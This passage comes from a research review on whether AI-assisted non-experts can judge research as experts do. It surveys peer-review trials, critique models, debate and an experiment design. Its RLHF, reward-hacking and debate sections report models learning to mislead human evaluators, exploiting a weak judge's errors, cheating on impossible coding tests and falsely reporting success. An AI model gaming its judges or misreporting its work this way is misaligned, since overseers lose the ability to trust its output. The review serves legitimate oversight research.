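| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

A major error is one that could affect the claims under test, such as a mistake in constructing a main variable. After adjustment for differences between teams and events, AI-assisted teams found about one fewer major error than teams without AI, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 1.7. They found slightly more minor errors, but that difference could easily be due to chance. They did not report significantly more or fewer false errors.

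The AI-led teams' results suggest why assistance helped so little. Teams led by ChatGPT found fewer than 0.25 major errors each on average, so ChatGPT could offer little help in finding them. Using it may also have taken up time or made people search less carefully, as in the earlier experiments on over-reliance, though this study does not establish the cause. In later discussion groups, members of the AI-assisted teams said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, but they had been no faster than the unassisted teams at reproducing results or finding a first error.

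Unaided researchers were not especially good at finding errors either. Some of the articles contained coding errors that the organisers had identified but not made public, and the average team across all three conditions missed about 85% of them. An assistant that reliably pointed to such errors could have helped a lot.

Experience with AI may matter. Among the AI-assisted teams, those with more AI experience found their first errors sooner, and those with the most seemed to be faster than the teams without AI. Both comparisons were exploratory and involved few teams, so the differences could be chance. The main results are adjusted for the participants' positions, which ranged from master's student to professor, but they do not show whether ChatGPT helped students more than professors.

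GPT-4o is far behind current models, so the 37% is very weak evidence of what an AI agent could reproduce today. The finding that people with ChatGPT caught fewer major errors may also be out of date. A better model would fix this if the cause was ChatGPT's lack of knowledge. But if people look less carefully when they have an assistant, a better model could make the problem harder to notice, because it would give them fewer reasons to be suspicious.

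### Help for conference reviewers

Two much larger experiments took place during real peer review, where researchers received help judging other researchers' papers. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of the reviews for ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. An AI system commented on nearly 19,000 of them, and the reviewers could revise their reviews or ignore the comments.

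Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. These 100 came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the typical effect was smaller. Papers for which at least one reviewer was selected for AI feedback had an acceptance rate of 32.3%, against 30.8% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Before the authors replied, 8.1% of reviewers who received feedback changed at least one score, against 7.5% of the control group, but the average change in scores did not differ significantly between the groups.

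This result shows that AI feedback can help experts express a judgment more clearly. It is weaker evidence that AI feedback can help them reach a better one, because Thakkar and colleagues designed the system not to suggest new criticisms. The system mostly asked reviewers to make vague complaints more specific. It could also point to a passage that answered a reviewer's question, but it rarely did because the designers required it to be certain and to quote the paper.

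In 2026 the organisers of ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, tested whether allowing AI assistance changed the outcome of peer review. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes one policy that banned language models entirely and another that let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to judge a paper or suggest its strengths and weaknesses. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers randomly moved 10% to the ban.

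The acceptance rate was 27.0% for papers under the ban and 26.5% for those under the permissive rules. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6, respectively, and reviews under the permissive rules were about 7% longer. A separate comparison looked at reviewers who were randomly assigned to the two policies but judged the same papers. The difference in average scores was again close to zero and very unlikely to be larger than 0.07 points.

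Many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive rules reported at least one forbidden use. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the policy rather than the effect of the assistance itself, which could be larger.

Average scores also can't show whether reviewers became more accurate. If assistance led them to rate good papers higher and bad papers lower, the average might not change. Acceptance decisions are a poor substitute for an answer key, because they depend so much on who is reviewing. Kim, Yoon and colleagues recount that when the NeurIPS conference sent some submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

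Kim, Deng and colleagues describe an earlier test that did have a known answer, in which flaws were inserted into papers at a major machine-learning conference. They report that only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. GPT-4 could find certain flaws. Reviewers who miss so much have a lot to gain from an assistant, but neither of the two large trials measured whether assisted reviewers caught more real errors.

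### Critiques for people who check AI output

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries of short texts. Paid evaluators who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who did not. The critiques also helped evaluators find flaws in summaries that people had written to mislead.

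Assisted non-experts succeeded here, but the task was easier because they could read the original text and check whether a summary had left something out or got something wrong. Finding more flaws is also only part of judging quality, since someone still has to decide how much each flaw matters. Saunders and colleagues also found that even large models may have knowledge of problems in their output that they do not state when asked for a critique. This bears directly on the fifth premise, because an assistant could have the knowledge a judge needs without conveying it.

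Two years later Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tried the method on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their model was better than paid code reviewers at catching bugs, including some that people had planted. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Evaluators also preferred critiques by assisted reviewers to those by unassisted reviewers in more than 60% of comparisons.

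The model sometimes invented bugs. Reviewers who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones because they could recognise some of its mistakes. But they were paid to review code and could often check a suspected bug by following what the program does. It would be a mistake to expect the same from a non-expert who reads a model's claim that an experiment has the wrong control group.

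### A sandwiching study without an answer key

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, February 2026) is a rare sandwiching experiment on open-ended work. It tests a system meant to help people with no software training produce a professional requirements document, which sets out what a new website should do. The system splits the project into small topics and asks the user to select or rank options, instead of asking for a full description. For a university website, for example, it asked whether helping people find information mattered more than attracting applicants. Users can also answer that they don't know or don't care, and the system adjusts its later questions accordingly.

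The score is the share of requirements in a target document that the finished document satisfies. With GPT-5, the system scored 67.0%, compared with 50.3% after an ordinary conversation and 48.1% when a coding tool wrote the document from the user's first request alone. The headline relative improvement of 54% comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 55.4% with the system and 35.9% after an ordinary conversation. A coding tool built on Gemini scored 46.4% without any conversation, so part of the improvement came from avoiding an ordinary conversation that had lowered the score. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system scored 61.8%, barely above a coding tool's 59.7%.

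AI models filled almost every role in the main experiment. DeepSeek-R1 played the non-expert users, and Qwen3-235B judged the documents. AI models had also written the target documents, based on real websites, and the list of requirements used for scoring. Zhou and colleagues also hired one human non-expert to work through 10 cases with GPT-5. The documents came closer to the targets as the conversation went on, but one person is far too few to show how non-experts in general would do.

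The simulation was reasonably faithful on single questions. Where human annotators agreed on an answer, DeepSeek-R1 gave the same one 68% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time. But choosing a plausible answer to one question is easier than behaving like a real user through a long conversation, with its misunderstandings and fatigue.

The larger difficulty for the fifth premise is that the simulated user had the target document and knew what the website should do, while the assistant had to find out by asking. Someone judging the safeguards proposal has no such knowledge and needs the assistant to tell them whether the comparison between attackers is sound and whether anyone needs the result. The system might be good for finding out what a laboratory wants from its research, such as how much it values novelty over practicality, but telling the laboratory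 which proposals are good is a different task.

### Juniors against seniors

No published study appears to have given junior researchers an AI assistant and compared their judgments of research with those of senior researchers. Such an experiment would come closest to testing the fifth premise, and the trials with assisted researchers and the studies of models alone cannot replace it.

In *Tampered ML*, Opus 5 scored 68.8% on single proposals. If senior researchers would score 65% under the same conditions, a junior who copied the model's answers would beat them. If seniors would score 85%, the junior would have to correct about half of the model's mistakes, without introducing new ones, to match them. Nobody has measured how seniors score, or how juniors score with or without the chance to question the model.

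## Research written to win the judge's approval

An experiment that compared assisted juniors with seniors would measure how well the juniors judge a fixed set of proposals. Most assisted-judge experiments also use fixed items. The MMLU questions, for example, stayed the same however people answered them. The sixth premise concerns a laboratory that uses the ratings to select or train the system that writes the proposals. The proposals judges read then depend on what they approved before, so their accuracy on the old proposals may be a poor guide to their accuracy on the new ones.

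### Picking the best of 100 drafts

Suppose a judge's score for a draft is its true quality plus an error:

score = quality + error

Quality and error both follow a normal distribution and are independent of each other. Quality has a standard deviation of 1 and error has a standard deviation of s, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + s²). The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the winning score at 2.51 × √(1 + s²). Quality accounts for 1/(1 + s²) of the variance in scores, and on average for the same share of the winner's score. This gives

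winner's quality = 2.51 / √(1 + s²)

winner's error = 2.51 × s² / √(1 + s²)

| Drafts | Quality and error of the winner when s = 1 | Quality and error of the winner when s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 and 1.1 | 1.4 and 0.3 |
| 100 | 1.8 and 1.8 | 2.2 and 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 and 2.3 | 2.9 and 0.7 |

When the drafts' quality and the judge's error vary equally, half of the top-scoring draft's apparent merit is error. Halving the spread of the error improves the chosen draft about as much as judging 1,000 drafts instead of 100. A laboratory could halve the spread by averaging the scores of four judges, if their errors were independent.

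Random errors like these make the highest-scoring draft look better than it is. That draft is still better on average than one picked at random, and its average quality keeps rising as the number of drafts grows.

### Errors that a writer can learn

A writer can learn to exploit a judge's systematic errors but not its random ones, because only the systematic errors depend on something in the draft and recur with it. Some of the models that judged *Tampered ML*, for instance, treated detail as a sign of rigour. A system rewarded by such a judge would learn to add detail to its proposals whether or not they were sound.

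Suppose a judge approves 90% of sound drafts, 30% of drafts with an obvious flaw and 80% of drafts with a subtle flaw. After each round, the laboratory trains the writer to imitate the approved drafts, so the next batch contains the three kinds of draft in the same proportions as the drafts just approved.

| | Sound | Obvious flaw | Subtle flaw | Share of flawed drafts the judge approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
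| At the start | 50% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| After one round | 69% | 18% | 12% | 50% |
| After three rounds | 85% | 3% | 12% | 71% |

The writer has improved a great deal, but most of its remaining flaws are now subtle, so the judge approves 71% of flawed drafts instead of 40%, even though it is as careful as before. An experimenter who measured the judge on the first batch would have greatly underestimated the share of flawed drafts it would approve in the last.

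The outcome is worse if the judge slightly prefers subtly flawed drafts to sound ones. If it approves 95% of the flawed drafts instead of 80%, the share of sound drafts peaks at about 80% after four rounds and falls to about 50% by round 30, while the approval rate keeps rising.

*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) reports a similar decline from selection alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote many solutions to each problem, and a weaker model scored them as the judge. On abstract grid puzzles, choosing higher-scoring solutions raised accuracy by about 20 points. On a set of programming problems, it raised the scores but lowered accuracy. Independent, normally distributed errors in the judge's scores cannot produce that result, so some wrong programs must have appealed to the judge more than correct ones did. The experiments covered only 28 questions in three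 domains.

### Training on approval

The best-known evidence that people can be misled in this way comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model typically learns to get high marks from an automatic scorer that imitates people's ratings. In the study, one small model answered QuALITY questions about stories and argued for its answers. Another wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes to judge each answer with the story in front of them, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

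| | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, scorer based on general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| QuALITY, scorer based on ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often.

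The question-answering results are now in doubt. In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code behind the results and found that the scorer never received the story, and the model received too little of it to answer about 87% of the questions. They repeated the training with full stories, a newer model and written reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, a less severe problem that may also have inflated the effect.

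Chandna and his co-authors accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but argue that this experiment is poor evidence of how strong the effect is in ordinary training. The original team replied that they limited the evaluators' information by design, since real evaluators often can't check everything. This reply is a weak defence of the experiment as a model of ordinary RLHF, but a better defence of it as a model of evaluating research. A scorer who can't see the story can reward only how an argument sounds, and a reviewer who can't see the raw logs is in much the same position when judging whether a paper left out unfavourable runs.

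Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a cleaner demonstration, though with an AI judge, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). They trained a model on mathematics problems, rewarded it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct, and used the true answers only for measurement. The reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The judge's weights never changed, yet it became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The problem appeared sooner when the judge compared two solutions, which should concern laboratories that prefer to rank proposals in pairs. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, reports a related failure in models that learn from their own judgments without a reference answer.

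The experimenters had the true answers, so they could see when accuracy began to fall. A laboratory training a model on ratings of research would see only approval rising, which happens both while the model improves and after it starts to get worse.

### From approval to undetected errors

Bowkis and colleagues apply this concern to a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research that is supposed to show the next generation is safe. They assume that the agents are not trying to sabotage the work. Their argument has four steps:

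1. On some research tasks, human judgment is systematically wrong.
2. Agents that learn from this judgment produce work that people approve of, including work with errors that people miss.
3. Later reviewers have the same weaknesses, so they miss the same errors.
4. Experience corrects the errors too late, because the laboratory may already have deployed a dangerous system.

The first step is well supported, since expert reviewers have overrated AI-written ideas and failed to predict which methods would work. The DeepMind experiment supports the second step for an AI judge in mathematics. But hard-to-see errors can make up a growing share of all errors while the total falls, as in the example with three rounds of training. Bowkis and colleagues say only that AI-written alignment research could contain more errors after review than human research does, and nobody has measured whether it would.

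Human researchers also write to please reviewers, but a scientist may get a few hundred reviews in a career, while a model in training can get many thousands of rewards. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks as evidence that models already produce misleading work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, so these figures do not show that training has made errors harder to see.

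For the third step, they add that agents may make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. But an agent is likely to repeat its odd mistakes, so a reviewer who recognises one could search for the rest. A more serious case is an agent that designs the measure of success itself, because a flaw in the measure affects every later study that tries to improve results on it.

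The fourth step depends on what the research is for. A laboratory that picks the wrong small experiment will probably find out when the result is useless, having lost some staff and computing time, but one that wrongly concludes a system is safe to release may not be able to correct the mistake. The argument is therefore much stronger against relying on approval-trained research for safety assessments than against using it to choose among small experiments.

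### Critics trained alongside the writer

One reply is to train a critic to look for errors a judge would miss. Geoffrey Irving and his co-authors proposed debate mainly as a way to train models, although most later experiments used it only to help judges. An early attempt to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Their debaters argued for assigned answers to QuALITY questions, so the result doesn't show whether training through debate improves a model's own answers.

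The DeepMind experiment tested that by training the same model to play both a solver and a critic, with a higher reward for the critic when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. The critic closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge's approval and training on the true answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. The solver learned to exploit a weaker judge's errors sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for much of the difference.

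The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a length limit, it won almost every debate by being verbose. The researchers stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left less room to explain subtle errors. A critic told to confirm correct solutions still learned to object to nearly everything, because training rewarded only objections. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate training teaches players to exploit the judge by default, unless developers restrict them. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which solutions became more accurate while the critic persuaded the judge with spurious objections.

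It is unclear how much training the critic needs. In the DeepMind team's preliminary trials, a fixed critic did no better than having no critic, but Arcadia Alignment found that a fixed critic gave nearly all the benefit of an optimised one. Picking the best of 10 or 20 solutions optimises against the judge much less than a long training run does, which may explain the difference. A fixed critic might therefore be enough for choosing among drafts but not for training the system that writes them.

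In the three successful pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, a critic reduced the judge's approval of wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points, while the judge's rejection of correct ones stayed roughly the same. They point out that rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

People are vulnerable to one-sided persuasion too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges sided in 121 of 196 debates (62%) with a debater who used an argument aimed at a cognitive bias. Judges who relied on physical or concrete evidence tended to be more accurate, though the groups were small.

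None of these experiments trained a model to write research. The DeepMind team expects judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from merely plausible ones when no objective answer exists, and it considers transfer to such tasks the most critical open question. On current evidence, the sixth premise fails when a weak judge's approval is the only reward. Adding a critic has partly fixed this, but only on tasks with checkable answers.

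### Fresh judges and expert audits

A laboratory can also show finished work to judges whose ratings weren't used to produce it. In the selection example with equal spreads, a fresh judge with independent errors would on average give the winning draft half its original score, which would show how inflated that score was. But if half of the variance in judges' errors came from errors they all shared, the fresh judge would on average give three quarters of the original score, and a third of this new score would still be error.

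Adding judges has the same limit. If the errors of K judges have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is [1 + (K − 1)ρ]/K times that of one judge. *SLMJury* (2026) applies this formula to panels of small language models. If ρ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of judges would reduce the standard deviation of the error by only 29%. In that study, the best three-model panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model.

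Different kinds of judges should help more than additional judges of the same kind. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce this risk. In Carro and colleagues' own experiment, majority votes by human judges were right 43.1% of the time before they read a debate and 62.5% afterwards. AI panels did not become significantly more accurate when they grew from three members to seven. When a panel consisted of copies of one model and most of them started with the same false belief, voting preserved the mistake. Discussion improved the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models from 58% to 64%, but those models also had different personas, so the gain may not come from the mix of models. The debaters in these experiments had not trained against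 the juries, so the results don't show how accurately a jury would judge debaters trained to win its votes.

Experts can audit a random sample of the approved work, and the laboratory should keep their verdicts out of training so that the writer doesn't learn to satisfy the auditors as well. After three rounds in the example above, about 12% of approved drafts are flawed, so a sample of 25 would have a 96% chance of including at least one flawed draft. If only 1% were flawed, the experts would need to read about 300 drafts for the same chance. That would take 200 hours at 40 minutes per proposal, the time researchers took in *TASTE*. These figures assume that the experts recognise every flaw. Wen, Zhong and colleagues warn that spot checks may fail because developers can be misled in the same way as other people.

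Auditors who do well on planted flaws may still miss the flaws that training produces. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on programs from their own RLHF-trained model. Human auditors could have the same problem, so a laboratory should test them on work from the system they will audit.

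### Training on checkable tasks

The most direct way to stop a writer from exploiting a judge is to remove the judge from training. A laboratory can reward a model on tasks whose answers can be checked and hope that the skill carries over to research that can't be. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests so that it might learn to design an experiment that reveals whether another model is honest. The two tasks seem related, and a model that predicts the results well may have learned a lot about why models behave as they do.

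But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model will learn to predict a flawed measure. Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that training on a growing number of checkable tasks will produce good judgment on the hardest research questions. Models do write well, but Bowkis and colleagues think this is because people can judge writing reliably enough to train it directly. To find out whether a skill has carried over to research, a laboratory would still need some way to evaluate the research.

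For the safeguards experiment, a laboratory could have a model predict how often each attacker succeeds, run the experiment, and reward the model for accurate predictions. The reward would not depend on a reviewer's approval, but someone would still have to judge whether a model that predicts such results well also proposes experiments worth running.

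## What a direct test of transfer would look like

A direct test would give less experienced researchers an AI assistant, have them judge real research, and compare their verdicts with those of experts and with how the research later turned out. How hard the test would be to run depends on which of three strengths of transfer a laboratory wants to establish.

| Strength | Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would refute it |
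|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Assistance improves non-experts' judgments of research | Assisted juniors are clearly more accurate than unaided ones | The gain is close to zero, and the data rule out a useful one |
| Medium | Assisted non-experts match experts | Assisted juniors fall short by no more than a small margin fixed in advance, even where the assistant is wrong | They fall short by clearly more than the margin |
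| Strong | Their verdicts serve as well as experts' verdicts for training | A model trained on their verdicts does research as good as that of a model trained on experts' verdicts, by a measure kept out of training | Its research is clearly worse |

Juniors could improve a lot by copying a good assistant, so weak transfer doesn't show that they contribute anything themselves. Medium transfer doesn't guarantee strong transfer. Even if juniors and experts are equally accurate, training on the juniors' verdicts would probably produce a worse researcher if the juniors' mistakes are systematic and the experts' are random.

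### Two stand-ins for research that nobody can judge

The judgments that matter most in AI safety have no known answers, so experimenters need similar tasks with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues propose two kinds.

One direct test would use a task that a domain expert finds easy to judge and a non-expert finds hard. For example, a statistician might see at once that a safeguards experiment has too few runs to detect a difference between attackers, while a junior programmer might not. Experimenters can treat the expert's verdict as the correct answer and measure how much closer an oversight method brings non-experts to it.

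Such tasks leave out the questions experts get wrong, which are the ones Bowkis and colleagues worry about most. A method could teach juniors to judge exactly as experts do, including the mistakes experts share, and still get a perfect score. Experimenters also have to check that experts find the task easy. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises controlled trials in which peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses inserted into manuscripts, and training them helped little.

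The other kind is completed research that is too recent for the assistant to have seen in training. The judge reads the plan, and the experimenter already has the result. The result can show that the experts were wrong, but only on questions that a result can settle. Research also stops being usable once newer assistants have been trained on it. Wen and colleagues collected 1,585 pairs of ideas, each with at least one idea published after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended. Those pairs are probably too old for testing a current assistant.

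Expert judgments and actual results work better together. If experts judge completed research before seeing its results, experimenters can pick out the cases most experts got wrong. Assisted juniors who did well on those cases would have learned something better than the experts' consensus.

### Choosing the research

The best artifacts would have unpublished results, and a research fellowship might be a good source of them. *TASTE* (Baig et al.) generated its proposals from 93 human-written ones that researchers had pitched to fellows at Anthropic. Each was for a four-month project with up to $15,000 of computing a month. Any that fellows carried out should now have results, though some may already be public. The rejected ones have none, and carrying one out could cost up to $60,000 in computing alone. But the experiment would need to include some of them, because otherwise it would cover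 only ideas that somebody already liked.

*TasteVal* could provide smaller artifacts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep its eight tasks secret, and their records contain many experiments that people and models proposed and the scores that followed. A judge could read two of these experiments and say which improved the score more. With only eight tasks, though, many of the comparisons would be similar.

Planted flaws would add cases with a clear answer. Ebadian and colleagues offer most of *Tampered ML* to researchers on request, but its source papers are public, so a model may rely on a faulty memory of them. One model wrote that it recalled the original paper, misquoted it, and chose the flawed design because that design matched the misquotation. Planting flaws in unpublished proposals would avoid this problem.

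The experiment also needs artifacts that can be checked only against expert verdicts, because much of AI safety has no better standard. *TASTE* is one source. Another is the collection of rated arguments behind *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). It covers the kind of argument found in philosophy and in forecasts about AI, where experiments can rarely settle who is right. Experimenters should report results on these artifacts separately, because they measure agreement with experts and have a ceiling below 100%.

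Within this collection, three things should vary:

- **Length.** The safeguards experiment could appear as a 250-word summary, a 1,000-word design and a full paper with code and logs. Half the copies of each version would give one attacker an unfair computing budget, and each judge would see only one version. If assisted juniors caught the flaw in the summary but missed it in the paper, success on short arguments would not carry over to long ones.
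- **Agreement among experts.** A separate panel would score everything beforehand, and the experimenters would keep the disputed cases. Disputed proposals with known results are especially useful, because the result shows which experts were right.
- **Selection for approval.** For some research questions, a model would write 100 short proposals, and assisted juniors who take no further part would choose their favourite. The experimenters would carry out that one and a few picked at random. If judges were less accurate on the favourites, their accuracy on ordinary proposals would overstate how well they would do in a laboratory that selects work by approval.

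### Running the experiment

1. The experimenters publish their analysis plan, including the margin that will count as matching experts.
2. They recruit juniors with general training in the field and experts who have published on the topics involved. They keep juniors who turn out to be unusually good.
3. They randomly assign juniors to work with or without the assistant, and do the same with experts. Everyone gets the same time per artifact.
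4. Each judge gives a verdict, a probability that it is right, and a reason.
5. Nobody learns any answers until the experiment is over.
6. The experimenters score the verdicts separately for artifacts the assistant judged correctly and artifacts it got wrong.

The four groups of people should also be compared with two baselines. The first is the assistant alone, with the best instructions the experimenters can find. The second is the score each junior would get by always accepting the answer the assistant favoured in their conversation. The two can differ because an assistant sometimes changes its answer under questioning. If assisted juniors beat the assistant alone but do not beat the score from always deferring, their questions helped the assistant but their own judgment added nothing.

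Comparing assisted juniors with assisted experts shows whether expertise still matters when both have the same help. But in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, researchers with ChatGPT found fewer major errors than researchers without it, so assisted juniors might match assisted experts only because the assistant made the experts worse.

A judge's reasons help show whether a correct verdict came from understanding or luck. Ebadian and colleagues looked at cases where a model picked the sound design in only one of the two orders, and had another model check whether its explanation had caught the planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6's explanation had caught it in 92% of those cases. The same check on juniors would show how many of their correct verdicts rest on a real objection.

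Some judges should score one proposal at a time and others should compare pairs. Every model that Ebadian and colleagues tested in both formats was 4 to 19 points less accurate on single proposals than on pairs. Getting an item right in one format was also only weakly related to getting it right in the other, so a judge's results on pairs are a poor guide to which single proposals it can judge correctly.

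The assistant must not be able to look up the results. Wen and colleagues limited their system's literature search to papers from before the cutoff date. They also asked their experts whether they had already read about the ideas, and dropped the three answers out of 225 where an expert had. To find out whether their system relied on superficial features, they compared its accuracy on pairs where the newer or longer idea won with its accuracy on pairs where that idea lost. They report that people were often misled when the more mathematically complex idea was the worse one. An assistant that makes a proposal's mathematics easier to follow could reduce that error or make the proposal seem more impressive. Comparing assisted judges' accuracy on pairs where the more mathematically complex idea won with their accuracy on pairs where it lost would show which.

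The plan should also say how to count cases where the assistant refuses to answer. Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the *Tampered ML* pairs it answered, but 73.5% if its refusals count as errors. A junior whose assistant refuses has to work unaided, but those cases should still count in the assisted group's results.

### How equal scores can hide a failure

The numbers below are invented. The assistant is right about 80% of the artifacts, and three groups of people have the same overall accuracy.

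| | Accuracy where the assistant is right | Accuracy where it is wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided juniors | 65% | 40% | 60% |
| Assisted juniors who mostly defer | 95% | 5% | 77% |
| Assisted juniors who check | 85% | 45% | 77% |
| Unaided experts | 80% | 65% | 77% |
| Always deferring | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Both groups of assisted juniors appear to match the experts in the last column, but the juniors who mostly defer catch only 5% of the assistant's errors, compared with 40% when they work without help. A laboratory would do better to use the assistant's verdicts directly and have unaided experts check a sample than to rely on these juniors. The juniors who check have kept their ability to notice errors, though they catch fewer than the experts do.

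To get enough errors to study, experimenters can include more of the artifacts that the assistant gets wrong. Recchia and colleagues, for example, fixed the share at one in four. Experimenters then need to reweight the overall figures to the assistant's normal error rate. The higher share of errors may also change how people behave. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in its research agenda that human auditors may struggle to stay attentive when nearly everything they see is fine. AISI's *Cognitive Science* calls for work on this problem, and a test of transfer could include some judges who rarely see errors.

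### How many judgments it would take

Suppose experts are right 77% of the time, the level of agreement that Baig and colleagues estimated for researchers on *TASTE*, and assisted juniors are right 70% of the time. The usual standard is a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). The number of independent judgments needed in each group is

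n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.70 × 0.30 + 0.77 × 0.23] / (0.77 − 0.70)² ≈ 620

Real judgments aren't independent, because some judges are better than others and assistance helps more with some artifacts than with others. If each artifact gets a judgments per group and each judge gives b, the required number grows by a factor of about

1 + (a − 1)r + (b − 1)s

Here r is the correlation between two judgments of the same artifact, and s is the correlation between two judgments by the same person. If r = 0.1 and s = 0.05, which are guesses, and there are five judgments per artifact and 20 per person, the factor is 2.35. Each group then needs about 1,460 judgments, from 73 people on 291 artifacts. At half an hour per judgment, that is 730 hours per group, or 2,920 hours for all four groups of people.

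Finding 146 experts would probably be harder than paying for the hours. If each expert judged 40 artifacts instead of 20, 52 experts per group would be enough, but the time would rise to about 1,040 hours per group.

Showing that juniors match experts takes more data than finding a seven-point difference, because a small study can miss a real shortfall. If both groups are truly right 77% of the time, showing that juniors are less than five points worse takes about 1,110 independent judgments per group. With the same correlations, it takes about 2,600 per group.

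Accuracy on the artifacts the assistant gets wrong is even harder to measure. If the assistant is wrong about a quarter of the artifacts, only 365 of the 1,460 judgments will be on those artifacts. After allowing for the correlations, that is enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 30% to about 43%, but a smaller improvement could easily be missed.

Existing collections fall short in different ways:

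| Source | Size | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | 192 people, 768 judgments | Research artifacts |
| Wen and colleagues, expert comparison | 45 pairs, 222 judgments | Assisted judges and recent ideas |
| Ebadian and colleagues | 1,858 pairs, 210 items reviewed by people | A measure of unaided human accuracy |
| Baig and colleagues | 92 pairs from 50 proposals | Results, and judgments by non-experts |
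| Jaffe and Sherburn | 8 tasks, 24 experts | Judgments of proposals |

*Tampered ML* has more than enough pairs, but its human reviewers knew that one design in each pair had been altered and saw the differences highlighted, so their answers can't serve as the experts' scores. On *TASTE*, extra judges could only partly make up for the small number of pairs. With 92 pairs and the same assumed correlations, each group would need about 3,500 judgments instead of 1,460, and even more because many pairs share a proposal.

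### Testing the verdicts as training rewards

Testing strong transfer requires a separate experiment. The experimenters would train three identical copies of a model that proposes research, one on assisted juniors' verdicts, one on experts' verdicts and one on the assistant's verdicts alone. As in RLHF, they would first use each set of verdicts to train an automatic scorer, then use that scorer to train the corresponding copy. Each set would contain the same number of verdicts.

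*TasteVal* suggests how to measure the outcome. Jaffe and Sherburn used the same coding agent in every run, and the model proposing the experiments never saw its scores on the final test data. In a training experiment, the same arrangement would stop differences in programming skill from affecting the comparison and keep the final scores out of training. Experimenters should measure results at several points, since research quality can fall late in training while approval is still rising.

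Even measured results need checking. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI auditor to flag rule violations in submissions, then confirmed them by hand. The most common violation was training on data reserved for validation.

The method works only for research that gives a quick, measurable result. If the model trained on juniors' verdicts did as well as the one trained on experts' verdicts, that would support using juniors to train models that design small experiments. It would be much weaker support for using juniors to train models that write safety assessments, because no final test score shows whether an assessment was right.

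### Who might run it

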